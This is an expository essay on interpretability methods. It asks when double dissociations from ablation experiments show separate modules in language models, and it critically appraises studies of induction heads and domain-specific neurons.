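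A double dissociation is weaker evidence for separate parts when a shared system could easily have produced it. Suppose a pair of deficits has a 60 per cent chance of appearing if two tasks use separate parts, and a 10 per cent chance if they share all their parts. Finding the pair then multiplies the odds in favour of separate parts by six. If the researcher had searched through many lesions for opposite extremes, a shared system might have produced such a pair half the time. With the 60 per cent figure unchanged, the same result would multiply the odds by only 1.2.

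### Two ways of copying in language models

Some interpretability researchers now recommend looking for double dissociations. In a guide to methods from neuroscience, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) say that a double dissociation is stronger evidence than a single one because it suggests "a clear separation of function between the two regions". They warn that a single dissociation may be inconclusive, but they do not discuss resource artefacts.

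In an early example from image recognition, Dobs and colleagues trained a network in 2022 to recognise both faces and objects without building in separate parts for each. Disabling the filters that mattered most for faces mainly impaired face recognition, and disabling those that mattered most for objects mainly impaired object recognition. They concluded that the network had split into two systems during training.

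Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) took the idea for *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* from the two routes in reading. They studied how language models copy text from earlier in a prompt. Previous research had found attention heads, called induction heads, that copy one token at a time. Feucht and colleagues suspected that other heads copy the meaning of a whole word.

To find the heads that copy tokens, the researchers gave each model the same random tokens twice and measured how much each head raised the probability of the next token. To find the heads that copy meanings, which they call concept heads, they added words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model divides into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then measured how much a head's output just before the word raised the probability of its *second* token. A head that does this may be carrying the whole word.

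They then applied mean ablation to the highest-ranking heads of each kind. In each test, the model read a list of ten words and had to complete a matching list, such as one of translations or synonyms. The table summarises the results for Llama-2-7b.

| Heads ablated | Copying nonsense tokens | Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Copying English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | fails | little affected | little affected |
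| Concept heads | little affected | impaired | little affected |

This is the kind of cross-over Shallice required, since each damaged model does better than the other on one kind of task. The failure on nonsense tokens is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the token heads because they copy random tokens. The model's continued ability to translate is more informative. The model could presumably copy English words by either route, so ablating both sets of heads should impair English copying much more than ablating either set alone.

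With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b also began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat exactly, changing the wording and word order but keeping most of the meaning. Feucht and colleagues compare this to a patient who read "canary" as "parrot". These errors support their explanation better than accuracy alone would, because they show that the model still had access to the meaning.

The separation was less complete in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating the concept heads also impaired the copying of nonsense tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating the token heads also impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused because this model trained on much less text, about 0.3 trillion tokens compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. This is hard to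 test with only four models, which also differ in other ways. Even in Llama-2-7b, some heads seemed to copy both tokens and concepts, and the separation was weaker for single-token words.

A failure to translate also does not show what the ablated heads contributed. Ablating function-vector heads, which earlier research had found to help a model carry out the task in its prompt, impaired translation too. Feucht and colleagues distinguished these heads from concept heads by transferring each set's activity from one prompt to another. When they transferred the concept heads' activity from a Spanish–Italian prompt about the word "child" to a Japanese–Chinese prompt about a different word, the model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child". Transferring the function-vector heads' activity between some pairs of prompts changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. The two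 sets therefore seem to contribute differently to translation.

### Varying the severity of ablation

Researchers can test for a resource artefact by repeating each ablation at several severities. Suppose three researchers ablate heads from sets X, Y and Z respectively, and each measures accuracy on tasks A and B. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Heads ablated | X: task A | X: task B | Y: task A | Y: task B | Z: task A | Z: task B |
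|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 98 |
| 20 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 95 |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 90 |

The results of ablating 20 heads from X and 20 from Y look like a double dissociation, with the same scores as the mild and severe cases in the earlier example. In the other rows, ablating 10 heads from Y has the same effect as ablating 20 from X, and ablating 20 from Y has the same effect as ablating 30 from X. Both sets could therefore be parts of one resource, with each head in Y contributing more of it than each head in X.

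Set Z is different, because when accuracy on A falls to 20 per cent, accuracy on B is 50 per cent after ablating X but 95 per cent after ablating Z. If A and B depended on a single resource, the same score on A would normally mean that the same amount of that resource was left, so the scores on B would also be about the same. The test is to find levels of damage at which the two ablations harm A equally, and then compare the scores on B. It works best when scores on A are well away from both chance and the maximum, because near those limits very different amounts of damage can produce the same score.

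Feucht and colleagues' study allows this comparison because they ablated increasing numbers of heads. In Llama-2-7b, token heads and concept heads affected different tasks over a range of severities, and the gap between translation and nonsense copying was widest with about 80 concept heads ablated. A single resource therefore explains this model's results poorly. The same comparison could help with Pythia-6.9b, where ablating token heads impaired both kinds of task. Suppose an ablation of token heads and an ablation of concept heads harmed translation equally. If nonsense copying were much worse after the token-head ablation, the two sets could not simply be parts of one resource.

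Varying the severity does less to rule out the possibility that both tasks use the same two parts to different degrees, because damage to each part would still produce its own curve. The most severe ablations are the most useful here. If task B needs some of what M1 provides, removing all of M1 should impair B too. If B is unimpaired, it either does not need M1 or has a backup, which the researcher can look for by ablating other components at the same time.

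## Appraising one study of modules in language models

Feucht and colleagues found a partial separation between two ways of copying text. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Pengrui Han and colleagues made the much broader claim that language models use largely separate sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, much as the human brain uses separate networks. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) had already suggested that models would need to be modular to succeed at real-life language use, although it accepted that a non-modular system could in principle behave the same way.

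### Forty-six tasks and one neuron in a thousand

Han and colleagues used 8 language tasks (such as making a verb agree with its subject), 20 formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 physical reasoning tasks (such as whether an object floats) and 9 social reasoning tasks (such as how someone feels after losing a competition). Every question had two versions with different right answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They tested six openly available models with 24 to 123 billion weights.

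To find the neurons that mattered for each task, they used attribution patching, the shortcut with which Sankaranarayanan and colleagues estimated the effect of swapping one neuron's value between paired inputs. Here *m* is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the other version's answer:

attribution = (*z* on the original − *z* on the alternative) × slope of *m* with respect to *z*

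Each of the two models with 32 billion weights has about 1.8 million neurons of the kind Han and colleagues studied. The researchers selected the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores on one task. While the model answered questions from a second task, they set these neurons to the values the neurons would have had on the alternative versions of those questions. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The table gives the average losses for each domain.

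| Domain | Own neurons, same domain | Own neurons, other domains | Other domains' neurons, this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning supplies 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain because it has so many tasks. Weighting the four domains equally would lower the figure from 25.9 to about 19.1, which is still a large effect. The overall pattern held in each of the six models, but for social reasoning the difference between losses within and across domains was not statistically significant.

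### Similar prompts and similar answers

Tasks in the same domain often share vocabulary, so they might share neurons because their prompts are about similar things. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks in two ways, by shared neurons and by prompt similarity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups based on neurons matched the four domains at 0.78, while the best of four measures of prompt similarity reached 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after the researchers adjusted for each measure of prompt similarity. However, the standardised effect was only 0.14 after adjusting for the measure that matched the domains best, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the others.

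Shared vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. But these controls compared only the prompts, not the answers. Judging by the examples in the supplement, 13 of the 20 formal reasoning tasks have numerical answers, and five of the eight language tasks depend on whether a word is singular or plural. The researchers scored each neuron only at the last token before the answer, where we would expect to find neurons that help produce particular kinds of answer. Some "formal reasoning" neurons might just help the model output numbers. Mathematics tasks shared more neurons with code tasks than with physical reasoning tasks, but several of the code tasks also have numerical answers.

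Prompt format is a related problem. Seven of the nine physical tasks give the model two labelled examples and then a new case to label, and three of the social tasks use a similar format. The similarity measures may have captured some of this resemblance, but the researchers did not vary format independently of domain.

The pairs of questions also limit which neurons the method can find. In three of the four logic tasks, the alternative version only changes "which is right?" to "which is wrong?". A neuron that helps compute what follows from the premises could have the same value in both versions, and would then score zero. The method may therefore have found neurons that respond to the word "wrong" and missed some that are involved in the logic.

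### The comparison with GPT-2

To check that the pattern did not come from their method, Han and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. They counted a question as correct only if the model got both versions right, so guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-2 scored 77 per cent on language. It scored 3 per cent on formal reasoning, 5 per cent on physical reasoning and 9 per cent on social reasoning, mostly because it preferred the same answer to both versions.

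In GPT-2, tasks in the same domain still shared 2.67 times as many neurons as tasks in different domains, by the study's measure of overlap. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and the remaining effect was small. Han and colleagues concluded that the modular pattern depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks.

This is good evidence that the method does not find four modules in every model, but weaker evidence against the explanations based on answers and format. A model that barely distinguishes "86 + 15" from "86 + 16" has few neurons whose response to that difference could affect its answer. A larger model might have such neurons and use the same ones for different tasks only because the answers are of the same type. Comparing one large model at several stages of training would be more informative, since its size and design would stay the same while its abilities improved.

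### Testing on a different task

Han and colleagues always chose neurons with one task and measured the damage on another, and they included every pair in their averages. This largely avoids the problem of picking two striking components out of thousands. The four domains also came from earlier research on the brain, so the researchers did not define them to suit their results.

However, some of the tasks are so alike that testing on a second one adds little evidence. Three language tasks require a noun that agrees with "this" or "these", and differ mainly in whether the noun is irregular or follows an adjective. Two arithmetic tasks differ only in whether the model adds and subtracts two numbers or three. Neurons that matter for both of two such similar tasks need not serve the whole domain. It would help to report the losses separately for pairs of nearly identical tasks and for pairs that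 share little except their domain, such as subject–verb agreement and naming the category that roses belong to.

### Three kinds of ablation

The main method removes information but also inserts values from a question with a different right answer, so it may mislead the damaged model as well as impair it. When Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with mean and zero ablation, the within-domain losses were much smaller, as they were for language.

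| Domain | Paired input | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

All three methods harmed tasks in the same domain more than tasks in other domains, so the direction of the result does not depend on the inserted values. But the model kept most of its ability when the neurons were set to zero or to their average, whereas J.B.R. could identify almost no living things. A small loss is not surprising after ablating one neuron in a thousand, but it shows that these neurons are not a whole system for physical or social reasoning.

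Mean and zero ablation also deal with the problem that paired inputs leave some neurons almost unchanged. A neuron that responds to plural nouns probably has nearly the same value for "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so the main method would hardly disturb it during arithmetic. The small losses across domains might then mean only that the method changed very little. Mean and zero ablation usually do change such a neuron, and the average losses across domains were still at most 1.3 points.

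### Baselines and controls

The intact models' average accuracy was similar in all four domains, from 81 to 85 per cent, so unequal starting levels do not explain the pattern. But the paper reports losses only in accuracy. Measuring how strongly the models favour the right answer over the alternatives, before and after ablation, would show whether language neurons contribute almost nothing to reasoning.

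Han and colleagues did not report a control with random neurons, but this is probably not a serious gap, because the neurons from other domains make a stricter control. The researchers chose them in the same way and ablated the same number. Ablating random neurons usually has little effect in such studies. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablating the selected units lowered performance by 7.61 per cent on average, against 1.68 per cent for random ones. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), ablating random units lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent. A random control would still help show how much of the loss across domains comes from general damage and how much from neurons that the domains share.

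Attribution patching can also be inaccurate. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy compared the method's estimates for connections between components with the effects they measured directly. The correlation was fairly weak (*R*² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the real effects. Han and colleagues don't rely on the estimates alone, since they measure the damage from their ablations directly. But they never ablate a neuron that is wrongly ranked low, so their lists could miss some neurons that several domains depend on.

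### Compensation and severity

The study did not test for compensation. This matters most for the small losses across domains, because two domains could share a process and still show only small losses if that process has backups or involves very many neurons. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that disabling a single unit in a network of a different design barely changed the predictions, because many other units carried the same feature. It recommends removing the feature from all of them at once.

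Han and colleagues did vary how many neurons they ablated in Qwen2.5-32B. These averages give the four domains equal weight.

| Neurons ablated (%) | Loss, same domain | Loss, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The loss across domains grew about fourteenfold, while the loss within domains only about tripled. We would expect this if the domains share many neurons that each matter a little. But lists this long also include neurons with little importance for the task that selected them, so some of the increase may come from general damage.

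A resource artefact cannot easily explain the separation of language from formal reasoning. Ablating the language neurons lowered scores on the 38 tasks in other domains by an average of 0.5 points. Since 20 of those tasks tested formal reasoning, their average loss must have been less than one point, unless other tasks improved. The same calculation limits how much ablating the formal reasoning neurons could have harmed language. Ablating each set damaged its own domain far more than ablating the other set did, which would not happen if the damage were to a single shared resource.

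The averages are much less clear for physical and social reasoning. Ablating physical reasoning neurons lowered scores in other domains by 4.1 points on average. If all of that loss fell on the nine social tasks, each would lose about 17 points, more than the 7.9 points they lost when social reasoning neurons were ablated. The real figure is probably much lower, but only the results for this pair of domains could rule out a shared resource.

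### Two earlier studies

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method from brain imaging. They compared each unit's activity on 240 sentences with its activity on 240 strings of invented words, and selected the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to sentences. Disabling these units by setting them to zero severely damaged language in all ten models, while disabling random units had little effect.

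The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. To find units for demanding mental work, the researchers compared hard with easy arithmetic. They expected disabling these units to harm performance most on the hardest mathematics questions, but this effect was clear in only three of ten models. Disabling units for reasoning about other people's beliefs had the expected effect in four of ten. AlKhamissi and colleagues used only one test for each ability, and none of their models had more than 13 billion weights.

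Their language result also differs from Han and colleagues'. After the ablation, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that such a model cannot do any task presented in words, so the ablation did not separate language from reasoning. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) suggest in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that the ablation may not have targeted language at all. A method that looks for large differences in activity is likely to select the few units with extremely large values, and setting these to zero does the most damage. The random control does not rule this out, because a random 1 per cent of units would include few of them.

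Han and colleagues used larger models, a different way of choosing neurons and a gentler ablation, so we cannot tell which of these produced the tidier result. They could find out by applying their method to AlKhamissi and colleagues' models.

Hanna and colleagues studied five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They compared tasks about the form of language, such as subject–verb agreement, with tasks that use language to reason or recall facts. For each task they found a circuit, the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when they replaced activity in all the other connections with activity from an altered input. Circuits for pairs of language-form tasks had a median overlap of 0.15, hardly more than the 0.11 for pairs that combined a language-form task with a reasoning or recall task.

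They then tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another, on a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is its performance on the altered input. The median was 0.11 between language-form tasks and 0.14 between the other tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions between the groups. The two groups therefore seem to differ, but a circuit that recovers about a tenth of the performance on another language task is hardly evidence for a single language module. Han and colleagues did not test whether their neurons alone are enough to perform a task.

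### Three claims of different strength

Han and colleagues' results support the claim that different neurons matter most for different domains. The evidence is strong for language and formal reasoning but weaker for social reasoning. It covers only neurons in the feed-forward layers, which come between the attention layers. Li and Subramani's results suggest that attention heads may be much less domain-specific.

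The claim that the domains are separate modules needs more evidence. Two tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9 per cent, counting shared neurons as a proportion of all the neurons on either list. For two lists of 1,000, that is about 230 shared neurons, so most of the top neurons for one task are not among the top neurons for another in the same domain. Tasks in different domains would share about 60, whereas two lists drawn at random would share about one. Some of the 60 may influence almost any answer, but the domains are clearly not completely separate.

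Other studies raise doubts about where the boundaries lie. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found no unified mechanism for words such as "any" and "ever", which normally need a negative or a question nearby. Han and colleagues included a task on such words in their language domain. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that units for reasoning about other minds also contribute to pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means. This could mean that a social system helps with language, or that the boundary between the two is less definite. That study's control was weak because it consisted of the least active units.

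The claim that models are organised like the brain has the least support. The study contains no brain data, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested directly against brain responses. They assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what researchers already believe each network does. In the models, the neurons for different domains were also mixed in the same middle and late layers, whereas the brain networks occupy largely different regions. By contrast, *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* describes models as lacking highly localised specialisation and partly resembling the brains of birds and small mammals.

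Han and colleagues compare the supposed similarity to the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds, which suggests that wings are a good solution to a common problem. But language models learn from text written by people, who write about sums, feelings and falling objects in different ways. A model might separate these topics because its training text does, which would make the similarity weaker evidence of a general principle of intelligence. As of early December 2026, no published criticism or reply seems to have addressed these points.

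### An experiment that could count against modules

A further test would be most useful at the boundary between physical and social reasoning, because the evidence is weakest there and the two domains share a prompt format. Researchers could write physical and social questions in two formats. In one, the prompt gives two labelled examples and the model labels a new case, for instance as "floats" or "sinks". In the other, the model answers a plain question by naming one of two things or people, as in "Which will sink, the cork or the chain?" or "Ali won the prize that Wei wanted. Who is envious?"

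The researchers would select neurons using physical questions with labelled examples, mean-ablate them at several severities, and measure how far the right answer leads the alternatives on new questions. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| New questions | Physical reasoning | Prompt format | Particular answer words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, plain question | loss | no loss | no loss |
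| Social, labelled examples | no loss | loss | no loss |
| Social, plain question | no loss | no loss | no loss |

If social questions with labelled examples lost at least as much performance as physical questions without them, that would count against a module for physical reasoning, provided the intact model performed about equally well on all the sets. Han and colleagues could try a rough version of this test with their existing results. Two of their physical tasks don't use labelled examples and three of their social tasks do, so they could compare how much the neurons identified from the other seven physical tasks matter for each group.
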